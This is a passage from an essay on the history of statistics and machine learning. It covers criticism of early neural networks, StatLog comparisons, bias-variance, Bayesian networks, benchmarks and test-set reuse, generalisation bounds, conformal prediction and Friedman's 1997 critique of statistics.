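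The publicity annoyed statisticians too. Breiman, in the same discussion, recalled being put off by "the hype about doing things the way the brain does". Bienenstock and Geman wrote that nearly all substantial pathways in the brain run in both directions, whereas signals in the popular networks run in only one. They added that people exaggerated the successes. NETtalk, a celebrated network that learned to pronounce English text, did worse than programs written specifically for that task.

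The statisticians were right about the brain, but many network users didn't care whether networks resembled it. Jones finds that most researchers in pattern recognition had stopped worrying about the resemblance by the late 1960s. Breiman changed his mind after five years of attending the meetings and refereeing the papers. The largest group he met there worked on problems such as speech and handwriting, often with tens of thousands of examples or more, and used CART or nearest neighbours if those did better. He wrote that a statistician who analysed data would first be asked "what's your data model?", while a network user would be asked "what's your accuracy?" He thought the network users were lucky to have no formal training in statistics.

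Despite their complaints, Bienenstock and Geman saw benefits in the publicity around neural networks. They wrote that networks were attracting excellent science students at a time when many statistics departments said they couldn't find any, and had brought physicists, biologists and others to problems that statisticians cared about.

### Weak comparisons and the StatLog project

Outperforming a linear model is a weak test of a neural network. Ripley ran careful comparisons in 1993, which Bienenstock and Geman cited to support the view that simple nearest-neighbour methods typically did nearly as well as networks on problems like handwritten digits, and often better.

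One of Ripley's examples used fragments of glass from crime scenes. Each method had to use a fragment's chemical composition and refractive index to assign it to one of four classes: two kinds of window glass, vehicle window glass, and other glass, such as that from containers. He trained each method on 89 fragments and tested it on 96. "Averaged" means that he combined the predictions of several networks trained from different starting weights.

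| Method | Errors, four types of glass | Errors, ignoring confusion between the two kinds of window glass |
|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | 41% | 22% |
| Nearest neighbour | 26% | 17% |
| Classification tree | 28% | 15% |
| Network, 6 hidden units | 33% | 15% |
| Same network, averaged | 28% | 12% |

The averaged network looks very successful when compared only with the linear method, but nearest neighbour, a method from 1951, does slightly better on the harder version of the task. One percentage point is about one fragment, and the standard error of each figure in the first column is between four and five points, so the data are insufficient to rank the best three methods.

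StatLog, a European project, made the comparison on a much larger scale. Donald Michie, David Spiegelhalter and Charles Taylor edited its report in 1994. The researchers ran about twenty methods from statistics, machine learning and neural networks on about twenty data sets. They measured errors on held-out cases when data were plentiful and by cross-validation otherwise. For some problems, they also weighted mistakes by their seriousness.

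In a 1995 paper on twelve of the larger problems, Ross King, Cao Feng and Alistair Sutherland found that the best method depended critically on the data set. Trees and other rule-based methods tended to do well when the measurements were very skewed and many of the variables were categorical.

The statisticians' objection was right about many early claims for networks, and StatLog addressed it with evidence that practitioners accepted. Its results didn't favor traditional statistical methods overall either. Ripley complained that many comparative studies, including StatLog's book, made poor use of the statistical methods, the networks or both. A skilled user may get much more out of a method than a novice, and a table of error rates doesn't show who ran each method. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that such comparisons also leave out important features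 of real problems, so the apparent advantage of sophisticated methods may be partly an illusion.

### Different answers from the same data

Ripley remarked that everyone who fits a given polynomial to the same data gets the same answer, but that almost no two people fitting networks will. He trained a network with eight hidden units on 100 noisy points from a known curve, using 25 sets of starting weights. This produced many different curves that fitted the points about equally well. Each came from a local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves.

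In theory, local minima are a severe problem. The squared error of even a single logistic unit, fitted to $n$ examples with $d$ inputs, can have about $(n/d)^d$ local minima, which is ten billion for 100 examples and ten inputs. Practitioners replied that gradient descent usually found a good enough solution. They were mostly right, though they couldn't explain why. They could also make some use of the disagreement between networks by averaging their predictions, as in the glass example.

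The weights have no obvious meaning. The eight hidden units can be reordered in 40,320 ways without changing any prediction. Reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights also changes nothing if the output weights are adjusted to compensate, because $\varphi(-u) = 1 - \varphi(u)$. Together these changes give more than ten million sets of weights for the same curve. Nobody can read an individual weight as the effect of an input, as they could read 0.94 as the slope of the line fitted to four points.

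That loss matters to a doctor who wants to know how body weight affects the risk of diabetes, but much less to someone building a machine to sort letters. Bishop (1996), who worked on networks at Aston University, tried to remove their "black box" stigma by presenting them as an extension of statistical pattern recognition. He attributed many common mistakes in using networks to ignorance of that field's principles. His approach made the predictions easier to interpret, for example as probabilities, but did not resolve the objection to the weights.

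### Bias and variance

Geman and colleagues raised a deeper difficulty, which applies to every flexible method. Let $D$ be the training set, $f(x;D)$ the prediction of a rule fitted to it, and $m(x)$ the true average of $y$ at $x$. Averaging over all the training sets of a given size that somebody might have drawn,

$$\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-m(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_D[f(x;D)]-m(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(x;D)-\mathbb{E}_D[f(x;D)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}.$$

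Suppose the true average, $m(x)$, is 10. A flexible rule, fitted to three equally likely training sets, predicts 7, 10 and 13. These predictions average 10, so the rule has zero bias, but their variance is 6. A stiffer rule predicts 8, 9 and 10. Its predictions are too low by 1 on average, but their variance is only 0.67, so its total squared error is 1.67, compared with 6 for the flexible rule. New observations also vary around $m(x)$, which adds error that no rule can remove.

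To measure bias and variance, Geman and colleagues used 1,200 digits written by twelve people and made them harder to read by flipping a fifth of the pixels at random. They trained networks of each size on many sets of 200 digits, usually fifty sets, and tested them on 600 other digits. For networks with four hidden units, the total error was lowest after about 100 steps of training. Further training kept reducing the error on the training digits, but the variance rose and the predictions got worse, so stopping early was a way to control variance.

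Larger networks had less bias and generally more variance, but variance dipped for the largest, which had up to 24 hidden units and so more than 6,400 weights. The researchers attributed the dip to complications of convergence and perhaps to stopping training early.

They concluded that a flexible learner needs an enormous training set to reduce its variance, and that for a task like reading any handwriting on any surface, a large enough set "exists only in theory". Neural networks were no exception, so the designer had to "prewire the important generalizations", for instance by choosing a measure of similarity that ignores small shifts and distortions of a character.

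The bias-variance decomposition is a mathematical identity, and the experiments illustrate it well. But Geman and his colleagues' conclusion that designers would have to supply important representations also depended on a forecast of how much data people would ever have and how networks with many more weights would behave. Deep networks trained on far larger data sets later learned many of those representations. Geman and his colleagues were right that structure helps, and they noted that networks with connections restricted to suit the problem were already beating general-purpose ones in 1989.

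### A theorem in the networks' favour

The statistician Andrew Barron gave a reason in 1993 to expect networks to do better than some rivals. Any reasonable function is a mixture of waves of different frequencies. Let $C$ be the sum of the waves' sizes, each multiplied by its frequency, so that a smooth function has a small $C$ and a jagged one a large or infinite $C$. Barron proved that if the inputs lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, some network with $h$ hidden units has a mean squared approximation error of at most

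$$\frac{(2rC)^2}{h}.$$

The proof uses the fact that such a function is an average of infinitely many units. If $h$ of them are drawn at random, the squared error of their average falls as $1/h$, as it does in an opinion poll.

Barron's bound on a network's squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of hidden units, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of inputs. If the designer instead fixes $h$ functions in advance and adjusts only their coefficients, as in polynomial regression, the worst-case squared error can fall no faster than about $h^{-2/p}$ for $p$ inputs. With 20 inputs, reducing the error a hundredfold takes 100 times as many hidden units by Barron's bound, but could take $10^{20}$ times as many fixed functions. The network's advantage comes from adjusting the weights inside the units, which also causes the local minima.

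In a 1994 paper Barron allowed for estimating the weights from $N$ noisy observations and obtained an error of order

$$\frac{C^2}{h} + \frac{hp}{N}\log N.$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, like bias, and the second grows, like variance. The bound assumes that training finds the best weights, which gradient descent doesn't guarantee. Ripley objected that such results apply to quite restricted classes of function, and $C$ can grow rapidly with the number of inputs. Still, Barron had shown that a flexible model need not fail when there are many inputs.

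### Bayesian networks

Critics correctly objected that networks, as ordinarily used, gave no statement of uncertainty, and the standard statistical remedy didn't work well. When Ripley calculated conventional error bands for his network with eight hidden units, they were too narrow because the usual formula treats the network as nearly linear in its weights around one solution.

David MacKay, then at the California Institute of Technology, and Radford Neal, who wrote his thesis in computer science at Toronto, took a Bayesian approach. They started with a probability distribution over the weights, called the prior, and updated it with the data. If the errors are normal with variance $\sigma^2$ and the prior for each weight is normal with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, the most probable weights minimise

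$$\sum_{n}\big(y_n - f(x_n;w)\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_k w_k^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}.$$

Network users already added the second term, a form of regularisation they called weight decay. In the Bayesian derivation, its coefficient $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the prior variance of the weights. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the weights have a standard deviation of 2, $\lambda$ is 0.01.

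MacKay, in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets*, used the framework to choose the amount of weight decay, compare different network designs and put error bars on their outputs. He also derived an effective number of parameters, which measures how many parameters the data determine. For each direction in the space of weights, let $c$ be how sharply the fit to the data worsens away from its best point, and let $\alpha$ be how sharply the prior's penalty increases. That direction counts as $c/(c+\alpha)$ of a parameter. If $\alpha = 1$ and three directions have $c = 100$, 10 and 0.1, they count as 0.99, 0.91 and 0.09, or about two parameters in all.

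MacKay approximated the distribution of the weights by a bell curve around a good solution. Neal instead used a computer simulation that moves through the space of weights, visiting each region in proportion to its probability. Averaging the predictions made along the way takes many solutions into account, and the spread of those predictions measures the uncertainty. Neal argued that with a suitable prior there was no statistical reason to keep a network small when data were scarce, and showed that sensible predictions remain possible as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. On this view, the danger Geman and his colleagues saw in large networks came from picking a single set of weights.

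Ripley criticised Neal for not checking that his simulations had converged, and reported that simple versions of the method had great difficulty covering the space. A decade later, Titterington was still reviewing rival approximations in *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models* (2004), because nobody can do the exact calculation for such networks. The Bayesian approach was therefore good in principle but required a lot of computation. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *Neural nets vs. regression models* (2019) that in 1994 neither he nor Neal found the time to try Neal's models on Gelman's data, so even a method with a noise model was neglected.

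### Breiman's questions

Network researchers were willing to listen to their critics. A NATO study institute brought Friedman, Ripley, Tibshirani and White together with leading network researchers, and its proceedings appeared as *From Statistics to Neural Networks*. *Brian Ripley's NIPS95 Page* lists his invited talk at the 1995 meeting of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), the field's main conference, and his tutorial there the next year.

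Breiman refereed for the same conference, and by 1995 he thought its contributors were picking up the wrong habits from statistics. In a short essay, *Reflections After Refereeing Papers for NIPS*, he noted the growing emphasis on mathematical theory and said such theory was not critical to the development of machine learning. He recalled areas of statistical theory that people had worked on intensely without affecting everyday statistical practice or even later theory. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Leo Breiman quote about statisticians* (2010), he attributed part of the trouble to envy of the "real sciences", because universities gave prestige to models and theorems "no matter how irrelevant".

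He allowed some exceptions. The theory of how to split a time series into frequencies had entered statistical practice, but only after Tukey's heuristic work on estimating them. Results in approximation theory had suggested a method for fitting functions to noisy data. He wanted more scientific inquiry, including simulations, simplified analogies, comparisons of methods and the occasional useful theorem.

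Breiman listed questions that such inquiry might answer. Why don't networks with very many parameters overfit? What is their effective number of parameters? Why doesn't backpropagation end up in a poor local minimum, and when should one stop it? MacKay had proposed a way to determine the effective number of parameters, and in practice one could use a held-out test set to decide when to stop backpropagation. The absence of overfitting was the hardest to reconcile with what statisticians taught about variance, and theorists would still be working on it thirty years later.

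## Shared test sets and other guarantees that need no noise model

The network users Breiman met could compare their accuracies only if they had measured them on the same data. They increasingly did this through shared tasks, or benchmarks. An organiser publishes labelled examples for training, fixes a scoring rule, and sets aside a test set, ideally hiding its answers from the competitors. Anyone can enter any method, with or without a theorem or a noise model, and the method with the lowest error wins.

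### Highleyman's punched cards

In their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht trace this practice to Bell Laboratories. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky wanted to check other people's methods, so they collected the capital letters and ten digits from fifty writers, scanned the 1,800 characters as 12-by-12 grids, and stored them on punched cards. According to Orr and Kang's *AI as a Sport* (2024), Woody Bledsoe and Iben Browning had reported 78.4% accuracy on hand-printed characters, but the same method achieved 19.6% on Highleyman's data.

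Bledsoe asked for the cards, trained his program on characters from forty of the writers, and tested it on the other ten. This was possibly the first time anyone had split a dataset this way. The program got about 60% of the test characters wrong. C. K. Chow used the same split and got 41.7% wrong, and John Munson's group at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7%. The data were poor, since people misread 15.7% of the full set, but researchers could at last compare machines on the same task.

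They were still wary of such figures. Highleyman offered copies of his data to anyone who would pay for duplication and postage, but called it an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". Munson was equally wary of his own group's scores and wanted a framework in which "the meaning and value of the result will be clear" if a machine got x% correct. Mendon-Plasek explains that a program that worked on one collection could fail on another, and that customers often cared more about cost than accuracy.

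Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's data may have circulated. In a 2021 thread reposted by gwern, Recht wrote that Highleyman considered the project a failure because the computers of 1959 were too weak for it. Highleyman had left pattern recognition by 1963, so this early benchmark faded without anyone having to reject it for lack of theory.

### Speech recognition

The shared test returned in the 1980s because funders had stopped trusting AI researchers. John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had complained in 1969 that speech recognition researchers behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, still paid for a large speech project in the 1970s. IBM started its own speech group in 1972, and Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist from Cornell, soon took charge of it.

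Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, describes how his group treated speech as a message sent through a noisy channel. A speaker puts in the words $W$, the acoustic signal $A$ comes out, and the program looks for

$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W P(A \mid W)\,P(W).$$

$P(A \mid W)$ is the probability of the signal given the words, and $P(W)$ is the probability that somebody would say those words. This is an elaborate noise model. But the group kept whatever helped the program recognise words, even if it was bad linguistics. A linguist had promised to write "a little grammar" for $P(W)$ but never did, so the group counted three-word sequences in IBM's internal correspondence.

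A sequence that never occurred in the training text would get a probability of zero, so the program could never recognise it. The group therefore mixed in the frequencies of shorter sequences. Suppose a word never follows the previous two in the training text, follows the previous one 2% of the time, and makes up 0.1% of all words. With mixing weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its probability is $0.6 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.001 = 0.0061$.

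Jelinek's group also found a way to compare the difficulty of different tasks, which partly answers Munson's worry. Their measure, perplexity, is $2^H$, where $H$ is the average uncertainty about the next word in bits. If four words can come next, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, then $H = 1.75$ and the perplexity is 3.4, whereas it would be 4 if the words were equally likely. Jelinek put the perplexity of IBM's first artificial language at about 7 and DARPA's at 2, so the same error rate would have been a much better result at IBM.

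In 1986 Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted the agency's speech funding on condition that researchers submit to regular tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) prepared the data and scored the results. Orr and Kang report that some officials doubted that measurement would help, and that researchers compared it to going back to first grade. But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

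One of the first datasets, TIMIT, came out on a CD-ROM in 1988 with separate training and test portions. It contained 6,300 sentences from 630 speakers, most of whom worked for Texas Instruments. About 70% were men and 92% were white, so a low error rate on TIMIT was weak evidence of how well a system would recognize other people's speech. Jelinek wanted far more data, and in 1987 he visited DARPA to argue for a large shared collection of text, which led to the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania.

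The linguist Mark Liberman, who helped find the consortium, thought Jelinek's greatest contribution, above his technical work, was to promote the "competitive evaluation of alternative algorithms" (Liberman (2010), *Fred Jelinek*). In Liberman's account, shared tests protected funders from exaggerated claims and let them see progress from year to year. Automatic scoring let researchers make many small improvements and keep the ones that worked. A community also grew up around the tests, and some laboratories took part without DARPA money.

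### From the UCI repository to ImageNet

Shared test sets spread through machine learning from a student's project. David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), wanted to compare nearest-neighbour methods with decision trees, and in 1987 he put a collection of datasets online. Researchers quickly adopted the UCI repository because it was easy to use. At a workshop in 1995, Lorenza Saitta complained that it encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements.

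NIST had collected its handwritten training digits from Census Bureau employees and its test digits from high school students. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun mixed the two groups and released the result as MNIST, with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits. Both sets now drew on the same two groups of writers, but this removed a difficulty that a real reading machine would face, which is reading digits from a different group of people than the one it was trained on. In February 1999, the error rates in LeCun's public table ranged from 12% for a linear classifier to 0.7% for a combination of neural networks.

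ImageNet applied the method to photographs. About 49,000 online workers in 167 countries labelled the images. Each year from 2010 to 2017, researchers competed to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, including 118 dog breeds. In 2012 a neural network won by a large margin, which persuaded many people to take up deep learning.

A public score can also show the value of an existing idea. *Datasets*, a chapter by Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of matrix factorisation, which predicts a person's film ratings from a few hidden traits of people and films. Researchers had proposed it for this purpose by 1998, but its advantage over rival methods became clear only when Netflix offered a million dollars for better predictions in 2006. Yet Netflix never used the winning entry, which combined 104 algorithms, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

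The statistician David Donoho gives shared tasks a still larger role. According to Campolo's *Loss* (2025), he argues that public competition, more than any set of network designs, made possible a new kind of computational science, which he calls "frictionless reproducibility". Researchers share their data and code and compete on a common score, so anyone can rerun the best method and try to improve it. In their textbook, Hardt and Recht describe machine learning as trial and error, which is sound as long as the test remains reliable when competitors try to score well on it.

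It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the tests, because these accounts come from participants and admirers, and computers and datasets grew enormously over the same years. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), Hardt concedes that the success of benchmarks is "more of a hindsight observation than a scientific lesson".

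### The theorem behind a test score

A test set does carry a mathematical guarantee, and a statistician proved it. Let $R$ be the generalisation error of a model and $\hat{R}$ its error rate on $n$ independent test items from the same source. Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963, in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, that

$$P\big(|\hat{R} - R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

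The proof uses the fact that a positive quantity can't often be many times its average. For any $s > 0$, the probability that $\hat{R}$ exceeds $R$ by at least $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most the average of $\exp(sn(\hat{R}-R))$ divided by $\exp(sn\varepsilon)$. Each independent item multiplies that average by at most $\exp(s^2/8)$, so the probability is at most $\exp(ns^2/8 - sn\varepsilon)$. Choosing $s = 4\varepsilon$ minimizes this bound, giving $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Doubling it covers errors in the other direction.

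For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 test items,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0136,$$

so the test fixes the model's error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

Now suppose that 1,000 people each choose a model before anyone sees the test set. The probability that at least one of the scores is off by $\varepsilon$ is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities, $1{,}000 \times 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

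$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 40{,}000}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.023,$$

or 2.3 points for all 1,000 models at once. For a million models it is only 3.0 points.

None of this requires a noise model or any knowledge of how the methods work, but the test items must be independent. Highleyman's ten test writers supplied 360 characters, for which the formula gives a margin of about 7 percentage points. The real margin was wider, because characters written by the same person resemble each other.

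The inequality is also conservative, especially for comparing two models on the same items. Suppose they make 500 and 450 errors on 10,000 items. On separate test sets, the difference would vary by about 30 errors by chance, so a gap of 50 would be unconvincing. On a shared test set, only the items that exactly one model gets wrong affect the difference. If the second model avoids 100 of the first model's errors and makes 50 new ones, the chance variation is only about 12 errors, and a gap of 50 is strong evidence that the second model is better.

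### Tuning to the test

The calculation for 1,000 models fails if people choose later models after seeing earlier scores. Richard Duda and Peter Hart warned in their 1973 textbook against "training on the testing data", and a standard statistics textbook advises researchers to leave the test set unused until the end. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet.

The damage can be severe in principle. If 1,000 programs guess the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about 500 will score above 50%, with an average of about 50.4%. A majority vote of those 500 gets about 57% on this test set but 50% on new questions. This 7-point error is three times the margin for models chosen in advance, even though the programs were selected using only their published scores.

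Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, confirmed that reusing a test set can easily lead to overfitting and proposed a remedy. The researcher uses the test set only through a program. If a model's training and test scores roughly agree, the program reports only the training score. Otherwise it reports the test score with random noise added. The method applies differential privacy, a technique for hiding individual records, though Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) says users don't need to understand the theory. In the worst case, the added noise raises the number of adaptive queries that a test set of $n$ items can withstand from roughly proportional to $n$ to proportional to $n^2$.

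Most researchers kept reusing test sets in the ordinary way, so Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar checked how much harm this had done. In 2019 they built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then tested models published over the years on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. *Datasets* equates the loss to about five years of progress.

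The models' rankings, however, stayed mostly the same. An improvement on the old test usually went with a slightly larger improvement on the new one. If researchers had overfitted the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most, since their builders had seen the most scores. Scores probably dropped because the new images differed slightly from the old ones, despite the researchers' care. Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou got similar results in *Cold Case* (2019) when they recovered 50,000 digits that MNIST's creators had left out of the standard test set. Error rates changed a little, but the order of the methods was mostly reliable.

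Researchers can only partly explain why reusing test sets did so little harm. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points out that good models tend to make mistakes on the same items, so a thousand of them amount to far fewer distinct models. Another explanation is that researchers publish a model only if it clearly beats the previous best, so most scores never influence other researchers. Both explanations depend on how people behave, and someone trying to cheat could still overfit the test.

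The statisticians' warning was mathematically correct, but the disaster it allowed for did not happen on these benchmarks. Munson's worry proved more accurate. An accuracy of 95% on ImageNet applies to one collection of images, and only the ranking of methods seems to carry over to others.

### Benchmarks for language models

Even the rankings are in doubt for language models, which learn from huge collections of web pages that may contain the test questions. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions but has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 68\%$ and beats a model that can solve 65% and has memorised none. MMLU, a popular multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions, enough for a Hoeffding margin of 1.1 points, but the theorem assumes that the model was trained without the answers, and adding questions would not remove the bias from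 memorisation.

Orr and Kang cite the discovery of test examples from GLUE, a language benchmark, in a dataset commonly used to train language models. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt suggests giving every model the same practice material before the test, so that all are equally prepared.

He describes two other problems. Researchers now combine many tasks into a single ranking, and adding a weak model to the comparison can change the order of the strongest ones. Researchers also increasingly use models to mark other models' answers, as models become more capable than the people who do the marking. Statistical corrections can remove these judges' bias using some human marks. But when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

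Older benchmarks have a simpler problem, which is that the best programs make almost no mistakes on them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) puts the best accuracy on MNIST at about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 digits. But classifiers that do well on single handwritten digits can do poorly on whole numbers. Wagstaff (2025) found this in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* by combining digits by the same writer into ZIP codes, cheque amounts and times. This is partly because a longer number gives a program more chances to make a mistake. If it reads 99% of digits correctly and its mistakes are independent, it still gets about 5% of five-digit ZIP codes wrong.

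### Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound

A test set measures a model after training. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, of Lerner's group in Moscow, wanted a guarantee based on the training data alone. But training chooses among infinitely many rules, so we can't add up the probabilities as we did for 1,000 models.

Their solution, announced in 1968, was to count the different ways the rules can label a given set of points. There are infinitely many straight lines, but they can divide ten points into two labelled classes in at most 92 of the 1,024 possible ways. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, $d$, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane it is 3, because lines can produce all eight labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, but can't produce every labelling of any four points. If the four points are the corners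 of a square, for example, no line can separate one diagonally opposite pair from the other, which is the labelling called exclusive or.

On $n$ points, rules with VC dimension $d$ produce at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings once $n$ is at least $d$, which is far fewer than $2^n$ when $n$ is large. Putting such a count in the place of the number of models leads to a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every rule at once:

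$$R \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + \sqrt{\frac{8}{n}\left(d\ln\frac{2en}{d} + \ln\frac{4}{\delta}\right)}.$$

Like Vapnik's bound for support vector machines, this guarantee holds whatever distribution the examples come from, as long as they are independent. For a straight line fitted to a million examples, the added term is about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence.

The theorem is useless for a large network. A network with tens of millions of weights can typically label a million images in any way. The count of possible labelings is then $2^{2n}$, because the proof compares the training set with an imaginary second set of the same size. The added term becomes $\sqrt{16\ln 2} \approx 3.3$, so the theorem limits the error rate to about 330 percentage points above the training error. An error rate can never exceed 100%, so this limit excludes nothing.

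The bound is so loose because it has to hold for the worst distribution and for every rule in the class, including networks that no training procedure would find. Later bounds use the size of the weights instead of their number, but *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes one that still grows exponentially with the number of layers. Hardt and Recht say that if theorists had a useful guarantee of this kind, practitioners would hardly need test sets.

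### Conformal prediction

A held-out set can also provide a margin of error for individual predictions. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed a method for this, called conformal prediction, in the computer science department of Royal Holloway, University of London, from the late 1990s. Suppose an ambulance service wants to give each predicted journey time a range that contains the true time in 90% of cases.

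1. Fit any model to part of the data, and set aside 99 other journeys for calibration.
2. For each calibration journey, calculate a score, the absolute difference between the predicted and actual times.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 6 minutes.
4. For a new journey, report the prediction plus or minus 6 minutes. If the model predicts 20 minutes, the range is 14 to 26.

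This works because, if the journeys are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new journey's score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100 when added to the other 99. The range contains the true time exactly when that rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90% (ties can only raise it). For $n$ calibration scores and a permitted miss rate of $\alpha$, the rule is to take the score with rank $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.

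The model can be a neural network that nobody understands, and the errors can follow any distribution. The guarantee still holds if the model is bad, but the ranges are wide.

The 90% is an average over journeys and over calibration sets. With 99 scores, true coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Coverage can also differ greatly between groups. If nine-tenths of journeys are in the city and the ranges cover 98% of those, they could cover only 18% of rural journeys and still average 90%. The statisticians Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, among others, proved that no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual case, under every distribution, without giving uselessly wide ranges. The guarantee no longer applies if the service calibrates in summer and it then snows, because the new journeys are not exchangeable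 with the old ones.

Statisticians have taken up conformal prediction enthusiastically. Lei, Wasserman, Ryan Tibshirani and two colleagues published a long treatment of it for regression in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2018. Others have adapted it to widen the ranges where predictions are harder, or to allow for known differences between old and new cases. The *Washington Post* used a version on election night in 2020 to put ranges on its estimates of uncounted votes.

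Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès, of Stanford's statistics department, dealt with changing data in 2021 by adjusting $\alpha$ after each case:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(0.1 - m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the range missed and 0 if it didn't. This is Robbins and Monro's dose-finding rule from 1951 with a constant step. A miss lowers $\alpha$ and widens the next range, and a success narrows it slightly. If $\alpha$ falls to zero, the method reports an infinite range, which can't miss. If it reaches 1, the method reports an empty range, which always misses. So $\alpha$ can never stray more than $\gamma$ beyond those limits. Adding up the steps then shows that, with $\gamma = 0.05$ and a starting value of 0.1, the proportion of misses over $T$ cases is within $19/T$ of 10%, or within 1.9 points after 1,000 cases.

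Like the stability proof for cruise control, this argument uses no probabilities, so it holds for any data. It also holds for a useless forecaster that reports an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty range the tenth time, so users still have to check how wide the ranges are and where the misses occur.

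## Friedman, Breiman and the debate inside statistics, 1997 to 2020

By the time statisticians took up conformal prediction, they had been arguing for two decades about how much to learn from computer scientists. In May 1997, Friedman argued that they should learn a great deal, in a talk in Houston on data mining, the search for patterns in large databases. Twenty years earlier, Breiman had organised a conference in Dallas on large and complex data sets, supported by two leading statistical societies, and Friedman asked how far the field had come since.

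### Friedman's argument

Friedman compared the data mining industry to a gold rush in which the largest profits came from selling tools to the miners, and he thought the vendors cared little about how well the tools worked. He also noticed that nearly every package offered decision trees and nearest neighbours, but almost none offered hypothesis tests, linear regression or logistic regression, which were the core of what statisticians taught.

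Friedman listed eight fields with useful methods that the statistics profession had ignored: pattern recognition, database management, neural networks, machine learning, graphical models (networks of variables linked by probabilities), genetic programming (which breeds programs by mutation and selection), chemometrics (the analysis of chemical measurements) and data visualisation. He said that all except database management and genetic programming had important beginnings in statistics.

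Friedman argued that statisticians had defined their field by a set of tools, such as probability theory, when they should have defined it by the problems that data raise, as Tukey had urged. The most glaring omission was computing. If statisticians had treated it as a fundamental research tool from the start, he argued, many of the other data fields "would not have needed to exist", because they would have been part of statistics.

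Nobody can test this directly. It is most plausible for decision trees, which survey researchers and statisticians helped invent, but much less plausible for databases, whose designers had to store and retrieve records quickly, or for the early reading machines, which engineers built for particular customers.

Friedman also said that people in other fields first judged a new idea by the heuristic argument for it and waited for theory or experiments before reaching a verdict. He called this "innocent until proven guilty" and said that statisticians did the opposite, disparaging or refusing a new method until someone had validated it completely with mathematics, preferably difficult mathematics.

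He conceded that the strict rule may have made sense when data sets were small and noisy. With 20 test cases and an error rate of 30%, the standard error of the measured rate is about 10 percentage points, so an experiment provides little evidence. With 10,000 cases, it is about half a percentage point.

His best evidence was a recent review, for the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*, of a manuscript that proposed a new procedure. The reviewer was "somewhat troubled by the absence of theoretical evidence" and suggested, among other things, proving that the method was consistent. The reviewer admitted that the journal had published papers supported only by simulations, but was not comfortable with the practice.

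This letter is very direct evidence of the distrust of unproved methods. The reviewer wanted a theorem and didn't mention a noise model. Still, it is a single letter, and Friedman doesn't say which paper it concerned or what happened to that paper. He also defended the editors, who had few pages available.

The rival strategy was for statisticians to concentrate on what they did best, "probabilistic inference based on mathematics", since the amount of data was growing much faster than the number of statisticians. Friedman called this position highly defensible and said it might turn out to be the best one for the field. It would require little change, but statisticians would have to accept a steady loss of influence.

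### Boosting becomes a regression

Friedman soon began working on boosting, a method from theoretical computer science, and his work became an example of how statisticians could adopt methods from outside their field. In 1990 Robert Schapire had proved that training further classifiers on selected examples can always improve a learner that is only somewhat better than a coin toss. Schapire and Yoav Freund later turned the idea into a practical algorithm, AdaBoost.

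1. Give every training case the same weight.
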